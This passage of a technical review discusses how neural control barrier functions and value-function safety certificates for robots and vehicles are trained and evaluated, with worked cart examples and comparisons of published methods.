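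| Input to the filter | 0.2% misses | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity | 84.0 | 78.0 | 69.2 | 55.6 | 36.5 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| Full state | 60.0 | 49.6 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| Planner latent | 66.8 | 55.5 | 40.2 | 30.2 | 19.5 | 10.5 | 4.1 |
| Jointly trained latent | 64.3 | 54.3 | 42.7 | 31.8 | 19.6 | 10.9 | 4.2 |
| Safety latent | 28.0 | 24.7 | 20.5 | 16.1 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 4.4 |

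A filter that refuses about 20% of safe actions can achieve a 1% miss level with the safety latent, 5% with the planner latent and 10% with position and velocity alone. The choice of latent matters most at low miss levels. Tightening the level from 2% to 0.2% makes the filter refuse another 12 percentage points of safe actions with the safety latent and 37 with the planner latent. At a 20% miss level, the three latents perform almost equally, so a comparison at that level alone would have shown no benefit from a separate encoder.

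The full state contains everything needed to predict a collision, but the filter that uses it refuses more safe actions than the safety-latent filter at every level. The small classifier evidently could not make full use of the raw coordinates. How many safe actions a filter refuses therefore depends on the quality of its classifier as well as the information available to it.

However, the planner reached 74% of the goals with the full-state filter, about the same as with the safety-latent filter, even though the full-state filter refused 26% of the safe actions in the log. With the planner-latent filter, which refused 30%, the planner reached 39%. The log consists of random pushes, while a planner proposes actions that lead toward a goal, so many of the pushes that the full-state filter refused may have been ones that the planner had no reason to make.

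## Requiring or rewarding a larger safe set in training

A network can minimize the basic training loss without certifying any states, so designers have to change the training to prevent this. They can require the certified set to contain particular states, but then they must know in advance that those states are safe. They can instead reward the network for certifying more states without specifying which ones. This requires less prior knowledge but can enlarge the set until the certificate is no longer valid.

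### Required starting states

The classical barrier certificate is a function B that proves a system starting in a given initial set never reaches an unsafe state. B has to be positive on the unsafe set, zero or negative on the initial set, and decreasing wherever B = 0. The condition on the initial set means the certified set must contain every starting state, so it can't be empty.

A penalty on sampled starting states can reach zero while B is still positive somewhere between the samples. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* avoids this by penalizing an upper bound on B over the whole initial set, so a loss of zero proves that every starting state is certified. Training succeeded from all ten random initializations on each of 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates training with verification,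 succeeded in 70% of runs on one six-variable system and 80% on an eight-variable one. None of these systems has a control input. The comparison covers success rates and run times but not how far the certified sets extend beyond the initial sets.

Requiring the safe set to include the starting states also reveals when training has failed. In the same paper, training a purely linear network for 10,000 epochs produced no certificate for one benchmark. Without this requirement, the run could have ended with an empty safe set and counted as a success.

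Requiring a state to be in the certified set usually brings in only its close neighbors. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* studies monotone systems, where it brings in many more states. In these systems, raising a state variable or an input never lowers any state variable later. The cart is an example, because under the same commands, starting further from the wall or with a higher velocity never leaves it closer to the wall. The paper proves that if the unsafe set has a matching shape, a safe controller exists exactly when a monotone certificate exists. It uses a network that is monotone by construction.

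On the cart, a monotone certificate that includes one state also includes every state with a larger p and a larger v. Requiring it to include the single state p = 0.5, v = −1, from which the cart can only just stop in time, therefore forces it to cover at least 68% of the largest safe set in the usual box (0 ≤ p ≤ 2, |v| ≤ 2). The paper uses this approach to certify an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. However, the condition on the unsafe set limits where the approach applies. If the cart had a second wall at p = 2, a larger p would no longer be safer, because moving away from one wall would bring the cart closer to the other.

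### Labeled safe states

Many methods for training neural CBFs replace the initial set with sampled states that the designer has labeled safe, and penalize B > 0 there. Some also require a margin. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) requires B ≤ −1 at states labeled safe and B ≥ 1 at states labeled unsafe. The gap of two units allows for errors in a network that reconstructs the robot's configuration from a compressed representation. A continuous B cannot jump by two units, so the loss can reach zero only if the states labeled safe do not touch those labeled unsafe. If B changes by at most G per unit of distance, the two sets must be at least 2/G apart.

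Obtaining the safe labels is harder. So and colleagues found that some earlier papers labeled the initial states as safe, some assumed that a safe set was available without saying how to find it, and one simulated the nominal controller for a fixed number of steps and labeled a state as safe if the simulation from it avoided the unsafe set. It is not clear in any of these cases that a valid certificate could cover all the labeled states.

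*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its sets of safe and unsafe states from the output of a safety sensor. If such a sensor detected only whether the cart is currently behind the wall, it would label every state in the usual box as safe, and 17% of those labels would be wrong because the cart could no longer stop.

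Simulation covers more of the future, but the result depends on how long it runs. Suppose the nominal controller lets the cart coast, and the designer labels a state safe if the cart has not hit the wall by time T. The states labeled safe are those with p ≥ 0 and v ≥ −p/T.

| Simulated time T | Share of the largest safe set labeled safe | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 6% |
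| 1 | 90% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 0% |
| 4 | 68% | 0% |

With T = 0.5, a cart at p = 1 and v = −1.9 is labeled safe, although it needs 1.8 units of track to stop. No valid certificate can include this state, so the loss cannot reach zero, and training has to trade off missing the label against violating the descent condition. With T = 4, every label is correct, but a certificate that covers only the labeled states already has zero loss, so the loss does not reward covering the remaining third of the largest safe set.

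T = 1 looks like a good compromise in this box only because the cart's speed never exceeds 2. A safe label can be wrong only at speeds above 2T. If speeds went up to 10, the designer would need T = 5, and a cart at p = 0.5 would then be labelled safe only up to a speed of 0.1, although it can stop from a speed of 1.

Ideally, the states labeled safe are those in the largest safe set. But as So and colleagues point out, a designer who computes this set with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability already has a certificate and doesn't need to train one. Using a better controller in the simulation improves the labels with less computation. If the simulated cart brakes fully instead of coasting, and the simulation runs until the cart stops, the labels are exact. The next section covers certificates that build on this idea.

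Some training schedules allow the descent condition to override doubtful labels. Vertovec and colleagues use a two-phase schedule, which they describe as somewhat heuristic. It keeps the label penalty in the loss after adding the descent condition, so the penalty's weight still influences the final boundary.

### An anchor state

A designer who cannot label a whole region can often name one state that any sensible certificate would include. Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, build such an anchor state into the formula for the certificate. They start from a function ρ that is positive exactly at the unsafe states, which for the cart can be −p. They then replace it with

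ρ\*(x) = (N(x) − N(xₑ))² + ρ(x),

where N is the neural network and xₑ is the anchor. For constraints on position, they add a multiple of the rate at which ρ changes, as in the higher-order recipe. On the cart, this gives

B = (N(x) − N(xₑ))² − p − cv,

with a positive constant c that training also adjusts. The certified set consists of the states where B ≤ 0 and p ≥ 0.

The squared term can only raise B, so the network can shrink the set given by the recipe but never enlarge it. The squared term is zero at the anchor. If the anchor is a cart at rest at p = 1, for example, then B = −1 there for any network weights. Training then only has to satisfy the descent condition. Liu and colleagues check this condition only on the boundary. An empty set would pass that check, but the anchor ensures that the set is not empty.

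They suggest using the equilibrium as the anchor when the task is to stay near one, and a state far from the robot when the task is to avoid collisions. If no anchor is easy to identify, they offer a variant that adds a smooth positive function of the network's output to ρ. With this variant, the certified set can be empty, at least at the start of training.

An anchor does not prevent the certified set from being tiny. Suppose the cart's network learns N(x) = 100v and c is 0.01. The certified set is then a narrow band in which the speed cannot exceed about √p/100. Full braking keeps the cart inside the band, so the certificate is valid, but the band covers 0.6% of the largest safe set in the box. The cart could still travel from p = 1.5 to p = 0.5, but it would take about 104 units of time instead of 2.

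### A reward for volume

To encourage a larger set, Liu and colleagues add a volume term to the loss:

R = Σ 1/(1 + e^(−B(x))),

where the sum runs over sampled states and B stands for the function whose sign marks the certified set. Each term is a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1. A state well inside the certified set contributes almost nothing and a state well outside contributes almost 1, so the sum is roughly the number of samples the certificate leaves out.

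The slope of the sigmoid determines how strongly the term acts on each state. If s is the sigmoid's value, the slope is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at B = 0, about 0.0066 at B = 5 and 0.000045 at B = 10. The term therefore acts mainly on states near the boundary. This is useful because B doesn't need to fall further at states that are already certified, and should stay high at states that are very dangerous. But the term also acts about 5,500 times less strongly on a safe state where the network outputs B = 10 than on one at the boundary, so it has almost no effect on a network that starts with large positive values everywhere. Liu and colleagues say that in their variant without an anchor, the volume term "may slowly create a safe set".

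They tested the term on a simulated quadcopter that balances a pendulum. The system has ten state variables, excluding the quadcopter's position, which does not affect safety. A state is unsafe if the quadcopter rolls or the pendulum tips too far. They trained with different weights on the volume term, chose networks with similar remaining loss, and estimated each certified set's volume from 2.5 million random states.

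| Weight of the volume term | Share of the domain certified | Certified states among the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00572% | 143 |
| 10 | 0.00836% | 209 |
| 50 | 0.0134% | 335 |
| 200 | 0.0191% | 478 |

The last column is calculated from the reported shares. Random error is about 8% for the smallest count and 5% for the largest, so sampling noise cannot explain the increase. But the comparison gives only one volume per weight, and volume also seems to vary between training runs. For their main results, Liu and colleagues trained from five random initializations and chose a run partly for its large set.

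The safe set's volume grew by a factor of 3.3, which is an increase of only 13% in each of the ten coordinates if spread evenly. The set fills a tiny percentage of the domain partly because the domain contains many states that no controller could keep safe, but nobody knows how large the largest safe set is for this system. For the simpler problem of balancing a pole on a cart, Liu and colleagues could compute the largest safe set, and their learned set reached 95% of its volume.

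Sample size may also limit the volume term's effect. The main training run evaluated the term at 250 states. If these were sampled uniformly from the whole domain, only about one batch in twenty would contain a certified state, and nearly all of the term's effect would come from uncertified states near the boundary.

### When a larger set is a worse one

Liu and colleagues compared their quadcopter certificate with two alternatives. One was a hand-designed CBF with a few adjustable parameters, which they tuned using the same objective. The other was model predictive control (MPC), which plans a safe trajectory at each step and requires it to end in a small set already known to be invariant. The table shows how many sampled boundary states met the descent condition and how many simulated runs stayed in the certified set after reaching its boundary. The ranges cover three nominal controllers.

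| Method | Boundary states that meet the condition | Runs that stay in the set | Volume, learned set = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned certificate | 99.0% | 99.0–99.6% | 1 |
| Hand-designed CBF | 78.7% | 78.7–80.3% | 53.87 |
| MPC | not measured | 99.1–99.5% | 0.08 |

The hand-designed CBF's safe set has about 54 times the volume of the learned one's, but at 21% of its boundary states, no allowed control can keep the system inside the set. Its formula doesn't limit how fast the pendulum may swing back toward upright, so it certifies states from which the pendulum overshoots and falls. Both certificates had the same objective, so the difference comes from the functions each could represent. The hand-designed formula had too few adjustable parameters to exclude the dangerous states selectively, as the neural network could.

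The learned certificate isn't fully valid either, because 1% of its boundary states violate the condition. It also leaves out safe states. In one two-dimensional slice through the state space, the MPC set is larger than the learned set, although the MPC set's total volume is only 8% of the learned set's. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the volume term, which expands the set only at scattered points near the boundary and can leave other parts of the boundary unmoved.

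### The price of volume on the cart

So and colleagues object that the volume term is positive for every certificate, even the one with the largest possible set. The term's weight therefore sets a tradeoff between enlarging the set and satisfying the conditions that make the certificate valid.

In the cart example, the higher-order recipe gives the straight-line sets v ≥ −ap, which are valid on the track from p = 0 to p = 2 for a up to 0.707. A larger a permits higher speeds toward the wall, and the certified states with v < 0 form a triangle of area 2a.

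Beyond the valid limit, following the boundary line takes an acceleration of a²p, which exceeds the cart's maximum by a²p − 1 wherever that quantity is positive. Adding up the shortfall along the track, from p = 1/a² to p = 2, gives

(2a² − 1)²/(2a²).

Suppose training minimizes this total shortfall minus w times the area 2a, where w is the volume weight. At the valid limit, the total shortfall is zero, and so is its slope, because the expression is a square. The area still grows by 2 per unit of a, so any positive weight pushes a past the limit, to the value that solves 4a − 1/a³ = 2w.

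| Volume weight w | Best a | Certificate fails for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.708 | p > 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.720 | p > 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.779 | p > 1.65 |
| 1 | 0.874 | p > 1.31 |

The first small step past the limit adds almost nothing to the total, which is roughly the size of the shortfall times the length of track it covers, because both are small. A loss summed over random samples behaves the same way.

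If training instead penalizes the worst shortfall on the track, which is 2a² − 1, the tradeoff disappears for small weights. As a increases past the valid limit, this penalty rises from zero at a rate of 4a, which is 2.83 at the limit, while the reward for area rises at 2w. For any weight w below 1.41, the best a is therefore the valid limit, 0.707. Above that, the best a is w/2, so a weight of 1.6 gives a = 0.8, and the certificate is invalid for p > 1.56.

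The objection by So and colleagues therefore holds for a summed loss. The volume term causes damage when the penalty for a violation rises no faster than the reward for a larger set as the set crosses the valid limit. The term's failure to vanish is not enough to cause this. A designer who penalizes the worst violation can use a volume term safely if its weight is small enough, but on a real system nobody knows beforehand how small it must be.

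Liu and colleagues come close to the second version. The critic in their algorithm searches the boundary for the states with the worst violations, and the learner then adjusts the network, giving the worst of these states the most weight. But the critic can miss the worst state, and the network may not be able to correct it. When they searched for longer than training allowed, the worst violation they found was 15.19, about nine times the average of 1.75 over the boundary states.

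### Removing violations before enlarging the set

A designer can avoid choosing a weight by enforcing the conditions strictly and enlarging the set only as far as they allow. Strong and colleagues do this in two stages. They sample states at the corners of small simplices that fill the domain. Their function W is piecewise linear, so its values at these corners determine it everywhere.

W starts negative at every sampled state whose successor stays in the domain, so the first candidate set is as large as possible and usually invalid. Each condition has a slack variable that measures how far W is from meeting it. The first stage adjusts W in a series of convex optimizations that reduce the sum of the slacks until they are all zero. The second stage fixes the slacks at zero and minimizes the sum of all positive values of W.

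On the cart's family of sets, the first stage would lower *a* to at most 0.707, and the second would raise it to exactly 0.707. The second-stage reward also never vanishes, but it cannot offset a violation.

This reward also doesn't shrink with distance from the boundary. Lowering W by one unit at an uncertified corner improves the objective by one unit, whether W was 1 or 100 there. However, the objective can improve without the set growing. Lowering W from 100 to 99 at a corner from which no controller could keep the system safe improves the objective as much as lowering W from 1 to 0 at a corner that then joins the set.

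Strong and colleagues tested the method on three systems with two state variables each.

| System | Sampled transitions | Iterations to remove violations | Iterations to enlarge the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no control | 441 | 34 | 9,966 |
| Nonlinear, no control | 10,201 | 12 | 66 |
| Linear, with control | 9,261 | 10 | 13 |

The two stages of the first test total exactly 10,000 iterations, which suggests that the test stopped at a preset limit. On the system with control, the plotted set comes close to the largest one, and on the nonlinear system it is larger than a set from a standard Lyapunov function. The paper gives no volumes for these sets. One iteration typically took between 1 and 110 seconds, depending on the amount of data.

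The method needs a margin at the boundary to cover the states between the samples, so it can only certify sets whose boundary states can move strictly inward. Like any fixed margin on the descent condition, this requirement excludes the cart's largest safe set. More samples reduce the margin, and the algorithm can add them by splitting the simplices with the largest slacks or those that the boundary crosses. Dividing the state space into simplices becomes difficult beyond about six dimensions, although Strong and colleagues cite recent methods that reach 17.

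They also warn that the final set can be empty. Their constraints imply that the second stage cannot repair this. Each of its steps solves a convex problem, so W can move continuously from the old solution to the new one without violating a condition. Before any state could join an empty set, W would have to fall to zero at some state while it was still zero or positive everywhere else. The condition would then require W to be negative at that state's successor, which is impossible because W is not negative anywhere. A designer who finds no certified state after the first stage should therefore change the data or the starting values instead of running the second stage for longer.

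### Combining certified sets

Valid certificates for the same system can be merged without further training, because the union of control-invariant sets is itself control-invariant. This is also why every system has a largest safe set. If B₁ and B₂ are two such certificates, min(B₁, B₂) is zero or negative exactly on the union of their safe sets.

In the earlier cart comparison, the set v ≥ 0 covers 60% of the largest safe set in the box, and the set with a speed limit of 0.5 covers 30%. Their union covers 75%, but the trip from p = 1.5 to p = 0.5 takes as long in the union as under the speed limit alone, because every state with v < 0 in the union comes from the speed-limited set.

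Samanipour and Poonawala (2026), in *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control*, apply the idea to certificates computed with linear programs. They fix a feedback controller and approximate the resulting motion with a small ReLU network, so the model is linear on each of many cells, and they use a certificate that is linear on the same cells. The program requires the certificate to satisfy the descent condition, but a slack variable for each interior corner of the cells lets the certificate leave that corner out of the safe set with a penalty.

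In effect, this labels every interior corner safe, but the descent condition takes precedence over the labels. Labeling too large a region safe therefore only increases the penalty, whereas with an ordinary training loss it can lead to an invalid certificate.

The program is linear only if the designer fixes the slope c in α(B) = cB beforehand, and the resulting set depends on c. In earlier work, Samanipour and Poonawala tried several slopes and kept only the largest set. They now keep all the sets and certify their union, which is at least as large as the largest single set and requires no further optimization. A single α for the union uses the largest of the slopes inside the set, where the filter can be least strict, and the smallest outside.

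The model is only an approximation, so they check the union against the true dynamics. For each flat piece of the union's boundary, they search for a state at which no allowed control can keep the system inside. If they find one, they measure the model's error there, add it to the model as uncertainty only in the cell containing that state, and solve the program again. Limiting the uncertainty to one cell keeps the rest of the set from shrinking.

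With three slopes, they certified a pendulum with limited torque in 46 seconds. With two slopes, they certified a second system with two state variables in 80 seconds and a cart balancing a pole, with four state variables, in 1,466 seconds. For the pendulum and the second system, they report that the union was strictly larger than each set in it. They show this gain only in plots and give no volumes, so it could be a few percent or much more.

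How much the union of several safe sets gains depends on how much the sets differ. If one set contains all the others, the union is no larger than that set, and states that every certificate omits remain excluded. Training with different slopes or starting weights therefore helps only if the resulting certificates omit different states. In the quadcopter experiment, the MPC set and the learned set each contained states that the other lacked, so their union would have been larger than either.

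But a union can be invalid where one of its sets is invalid. On the cart, combining the valid set v ≥ −p/√2 with the larger set v ≥ −p gives v ≥ −p, which is invalid for p > 1. The learned set for the quadcopter violates the descent condition at 1% of its boundary states, and a union that included this set could violate the condition there too.

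## Certificates computed from the value of a policy

The training methods described so far search for a function that meets the conditions for a certificate. Many functions do, and most are useless. Instead of searching, So and colleagues fix a controller, called a policy, and compute a certificate by learning the worst constraint value that the system will ever reach under it. This needs no labeled safe states and no volume term.

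Let h be a function that is positive exactly at the unsafe states, such as −p for the cart. If the policy π takes the system from x through the states x_t, the policy value function is

V(x) = sup h(x_t) over all t ≥ 0,

where sup stands for the highest value reached or approached. The Hamilton-Jacobi value introduced earlier is the lowest peak that any controller can achieve. Here the controller is given, so a simulation can replace the search over controls.

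### Why the value is a certificate

At time zero the system is still at x, so V(x) ≥ h(x), and V is positive at every unsafe state. This is the first CBF condition. As the system follows the policy, less of the trajectory remains ahead of it. The highest value over fewer times cannot be larger, so V never rises under π, which means V̇ ≤ 0. Wherever V ≤ 0, −α(V) is zero or positive. Therefore

V̇ ≤ 0 ≤ −α(V),

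and the policy's own action satisfies the descent condition. The argument works for every α, so a designer can choose the filter's c after training without making the certificate invalid.

V(x) ≤ 0 means that h never rises above zero on the trajectory from x. The certified set therefore contains exactly the states from which π stays safe forever. So et al. conclude that a filter built on V keeps the system safe at least when it starts in one of those states, whichever nominal controller the filter corrects.

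The proof takes the derivative of V, which may not exist everywhere. To allow for kinks, So and colleagues use a weaker notion of solution (the viscosity solution), but a filter still needs a usable gradient. Suppose the cart's policy is to coast. V is then −p when v ≥ 0 and infinite when v < 0, because a coasting cart that approaches the wall eventually passes it. For a cart at rest at p = 1, the gradient of −p gives V̇ = 0 under every control. The filter therefore allows full acceleration toward the wall, and the cart leaves the certified set at once. A network would smooth the jump at v = 0 into a steep slope, but the filter would work only if that slope began early enough.

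### The policy determines the size of the set

Suppose the policy brakes at half strength, u = 0.5, whenever the cart approaches the wall, and otherwise coasts. The cart then needs v² units of track to stop, twice the minimum, so V = v² − p for v < 0 and V = −p for v ≥ 0. The certified set is p ≥ v² when the cart is approaching the wall and p ≥ 0 otherwise. Its area in the usual box is 4 + 4√2/3 ≈ 5.89, or 88% of the largest safe set. Under full braking, V is the exact certificate found at the start, and the certified set is the largest safe set.

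| Policy | Certified states with v < 0 | Share of the largest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Brake fully | p ≥ v²/2 | 100% |
| Brake at half strength | p ≥ v² | 88% |
| Brake at a tenth of full strength | p ≥ 5v² | 73% |
| Coast | none | 60% |
| Always accelerate toward the wall | none | 0% |

In the last row, the cart hits the wall from every state, so not even the states with v ≥ 0 are in the safe set. If h has an upper limit of 1, the value of this policy is V = 1 everywhere, which is the constant certificate from the earlier discussion of empty sets. V is still valid, and it is the correct value for a very bad policy.

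Like the braking controller discussed earlier, the policy only has to supply the certificate, while a different controller does the task. But the equivalent of full braking is harder to write down for an aircraft or a team of drones.

### Policy iteration

Policy iteration alternates between computing the value of a policy and using that value to improve the policy. In the usual version, the new policy uses the control that makes V fall fastest at each state. For the half-braking cart, V̇ = |v|(1 − 2u) when v < 0, which is lowest at u = 1. One step therefore leads to full braking, and the certified share rises from 88% to 100%.

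So and colleagues pass the old policy's actions through a safety filter built on V, take the filtered policy as the new policy, compute its value, and repeat. The new policy stays safe from at least the same starting states as the old one. It may also stay safe from others, because the filter requires V to fall wherever V is positive, so it brakes harder than the old policy in places where that policy would have failed.

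On the cart, this version narrowly fails. From p = 1.5 and v = −1.5, braking at half strength stops the cart 0.75 units past the wall, while full braking would stop it in front. A filter with c = 1 that brakes fully where its program has no solution stops the cart about 0.1 units past the wall. With c = 10, the overshoot is less than a millionth of a unit. But the filter makes the smallest correction that meets the condition, so V decays exponentially and never reaches zero. Strictly speaking, the certified set has not grown. If the filter adds a small buffer and uses V + 0.01 with c = 10, the cart stops in front of the wall.

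In experiments by So and colleagues on a double integrator, the certificate covered almost the whole largest safe set after two iterations. Policy iteration is known to converge quickly, under certain assumptions, for ordinary costs that add up over time, but So and colleagues do not know whether the same holds for a cost that is a maximum over time.

### The empty set returns as a constant

No simulation can run forever. Training instead uses runs of some length T and splits the maximum in two:

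V(x₀) = max{ highest h(x_t) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, V(x_T) }.

The network's own estimate at the end of the run stands in for everything that happens later. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over the runs.

A large enough constant also solves this equation, as So and colleagues point out. If V = a at every state, and a is at least as large as the highest value of h, both sides equal a. The loss is then zero everywhere, even though the network certifies nothing. The calculation was meant to rule out useless solutions, but the equation that makes it practical has many.

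A cart at rest shows how such an error can persist. At p = 0.5 and v = 0, under a braking policy, the equation becomes V = max{−0.5, V}, which any V ≥ −0.5 satisfies. If the network outputs 1 there, the equation passes this value back to every state from which braking ends at p = 0.5, and none of those states is certified. More simulated runs do not help, because each one ends by using the same wrong estimate.

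All these false solutions can leave out states from which the policy is safe, but they cannot certify a state from which it fails, because they are never smaller than the true V. This follows from applying the equation repeatedly along a trajectory, which shows that any solution is at least as large as h at every later time. A false solution with a usable gradient also meets both CBF conditions, so checking those conditions would not show that it is false.

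### How discounting removes the constant

So and colleagues use a discounted value to rule the constant out:

V_λ(x₀) = sup over t ≥ 0 of { ∫₀ᵗ λe^(−λs) h(x_s) ds + e^(−λt) h(x_t) }.

For each t, the weights on h add up to one, so the expression in braces is a weighted average of h along the trajectory up to time t. V_λ is the highest such average. The discount rate λ controls how fast the weights shrink, and values of h at times much later than 1/λ get little weight.

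The corresponding recursion multiplies the estimate at the end of a run by e^(−λT). Suppose two bounded functions both solved the recursion, and the largest gap between them was D. Their right-hand sides could differ by at most e^(−λT)D, so D ≤ e^(−λT)D. This requires D = 0, so the recursion has only one bounded solution. The update is a contraction, meaning that each application brings any two estimates closer together.

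For the resting cart, the only solution is now V = −0.5. If the network's initial estimate there is 1, each update replaces it with a weighted average of the old estimate and −0.5, which multiplies the error by e^(−λT). A constant estimate cannot persist at any other state either, unless h is constant.

### The price of discounting

An average cannot exceed a maximum, so V_λ is never larger than V. Discounting can therefore only add states to the certified set, and the policy may fail from some of them. This error is the opposite of the one from the false constants, and it is more dangerous.

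Under full braking, the discounted value certifies an approaching cart if

p ≥ |v|/λ − (1 − e^(−λ|v|))/λ².

As λ approaches zero, the right side becomes v²/2, the true stopping distance. The table shows the results for larger λ in the usual box.

| Discount rate λ | Track required at speed 2 | Certified states that no controller can save |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.87 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 4% |
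| 1 | 1.14 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 15% |
| Very large | 0 | 17% |

At very large λ, V_λ equals h, the current constraint value. The certificate is then the invalid candidate B = −p from earlier, which marks every cart that has not yet hit the wall as safe.

The discounted value also violates the descent condition. Where V_λ is above h, it rises under the policy at the rate λ(V_λ − h). On the edge of the certified set, where V_λ = 0, this rate is λp for the cart. With λ = 1 and a speed of 2, V_λ rises there at a rate of 1.14 even under maximum braking, and no control satisfies the filter's constraint.

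A weak policy and a strong discount can cause errors that offset each other in a volume score. With half-strength braking and λ = 1, the certified area is 101% of the area of the largest safe set, even though the certificate leaves out some carts slower than about 1.28 that could stop and includes some faster ones that could not.

So and colleagues start training with a small λ and gradually lower it to zero. Constants are solutions again at λ = 0, so the schedule relies on the network being close to the true value by then. They also observed that discounting can help policy iteration when the first policy is poor, and left the analysis to later work. The cart example may show one reason. If the policy always accelerates toward the wall, the undiscounted value is infinite everywhere, so its gradient can't be used to improve the policy. With λ = 1, the value is finite, 1 − v − p for v < 1,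 and it falls fastest at u = 1. One step of ordinary policy iteration then replaces the original policy, which certifies nothing, with one that is safe from every state in the largest safe set.

### Where the system is safe and where the controller may act

In their experiments, So and colleagues plot two regions for each filter. The safe region contains the starting states from which the filtered system stays safe. The filter boundary encloses the states where the nominal controller can influence the filter's output. For a CBF, they take these states to be the certified set.

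The two regions can differ greatly. Suppose a filter on the cart certifies only the disk of radius 0.1 around rest at p = 1 and brakes fully everywhere outside it. The filtered cart is safe from every state in the largest safe set, so its safe region is as large as possible. But a cart that comes to rest outside the disk stays there, because the nominal controller can influence it only inside the disk, which covers 0.5% of the largest safe set. A plot of safe starting states alone would not show this problem.

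So and colleagues compare their method with a neural CBF trained on labeled safe states, the volume-rewarding method of Liu and colleagues, a hand-designed higher-order CBF, model predictive control and, where the dynamics are polynomial, sum-of-squares programming. All the networks have three layers of 256 neurons. There are four test systems:

- The double integrator has to stay within |p| ≤ 1. Every filter keeps it safe from some states, but only the policy value function does well on both regions.
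- The Segway has to keep its handlebars within 0.3π of upright and its position within 2 units of the center. The new method's advantage is larger here, again in both regions.
- The F-16 has 16 state variables and three controls, and has to stay within a range of altitudes while the nominal controller dives nose-first at the ground. In the plotted two-dimensional slice, the new method recovers much more of the safe set than the alternatives.
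- The two quadcopters, with 12 state variables in all, have to stay within communication range of each other and avoid an obstacle that can move faster than they can. Their nominal controller flies in a circle and ignores both constraints.

The quadcopters are the most informative test of policy iteration, because their first policy is unsafe from many states. Two iterations reduced the share of unsafe starting states to nearly zero, 90% lower than with the next best method. This reduction is relative, so if the next best filter failed from 10% of the samples, the new one would fail from 1%. A hardware test used two custom drones, with Boston Dynamics' walking robot Spot as the moving obstacle.

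Some of the baselines were at a disadvantage. For the neural CBF, So and colleagues labeled a set around the equilibrium point as safe, which may have covered too little. They also ran model predictive control without the usual requirement that each plan end in a known invariant set. The comparison shows how the alternatives perform when nobody knows a good safe set beforehand, which is the situation the method is meant for. However, better labels could have narrowed the gap.

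So and colleagues report no verification of their learned functions, and the theorem covers only the exact value function, not a network's approximation of it. An error that raises V makes the filter more cautious, but one that lowers V near the boundary can certify a state from which a crash is unavoidable. The method also needs an accurate model of the dynamics because all the training data comes from simulated runs.

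### Learning the value of the best policy

Policy iteration approaches the best policy in steps. Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, can aim for its value directly. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made this possible by introducing a time-discounted form of the safety problem whose update is a contraction. In discrete time, with x⁺ for the next state, the equation is

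V(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{ h(x), min over u of V(x⁺) }.

*λ-Reachability* (2026), which uses the version for a fixed policy, interprets γ as the probability that an episode continues for another step. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted value. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the time step. With steps of 0.02 units of time, γ = 0.99 corresponds to a λ of about 0.5. At that λ, failure is unavoidable from 4% of the certified states in the cart table.

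If the learning succeeds, the minimum over u gives the largest safe set, whereas a fixed policy gives only the set which that policy keeps safe. But the learner has to find good controls and estimate their value at the same time. Because deep reinforcement learning can be less stable and need more computation, So and colleagues prefer to evaluate a given policy.

Later work tries to keep the contraction without moving the boundary. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply the constraint value itself by a discount factor. They develop the theory for reaching a target and state that it carries over to avoidance. In that case, the value of a trajectory is the maximum of e^(−λt)h(x_t) over time. Because the discount factor is always positive, it preserves the sign of h, so the value is positive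 exactly when the system enters the unsafe set. They prove that the corresponding update is a contraction, and in their numerical tests the boundary agrees closely with grid solutions.

This value has the correct boundary, but it is not a good filter. Over an infinite horizon, e^(−λt)h(x_t) tends to zero on every safe trajectory of the cart, so the value is zero throughout the safe set, and its gradient is zero in the interior. A filter would therefore have no warning before the cart reached the boundary. A finite horizon gives negative values, but with λ = 1 and a horizon of 10, a cart resting at p = 1 has a value of only −0.000045, and a small error in a network could change its sign.

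### Certificates from a differential equation

A physics-informed neural network learns to satisfy a differential equation at sampled points. Agrawal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Control Barrier Functions from Physics Informed Neural Networks*, use this approach for safety certificates. Their function W is less than 1 inside the safe set, equals 1 outside it, and satisfies

Ẇ = −Ψ(1 − W),

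where Ψ is a positive function outside the states where it has to vanish. The bounded range makes W easier to learn than a barrier that goes to infinity at the boundary, and the designer can choose a lower threshold than 1 for a more cautious set. They trained on 10,000 random samples for 2,000 epochs and tested the method on an inverted pendulum, a ground vehicle and an aerial vehicle among obstacles.

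The constant W = 1 also solves this equation, since it makes both sides zero, but it certifies no state. The loss penalizes wrong values on the edge of the training domain, but the correct value there is 1 if the domain extends beyond the safe set on all sides, as the theorem assumes. The penalty on states labeled unsafe also pushes W toward 1. Only the penalty on states labeled safe, where W should be near zero, rules the constant out. Agrawal, Tayal and colleagues describe these labels as optional but helpful, but in this setting the loss allows a solution that certifies no state unless there is at least one safe label.

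### Value functions for robots with cameras

In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) learn the discounted value from a latent, a compressed representation of camera images. People label images as failures or not, and a classifier trained on these labels replaces h. Earlier filters of this kind switch abruptly to a backup policy when the nominal action looks dangerous. Nakamura and colleagues want a CBF-style filter that makes a smaller correction.

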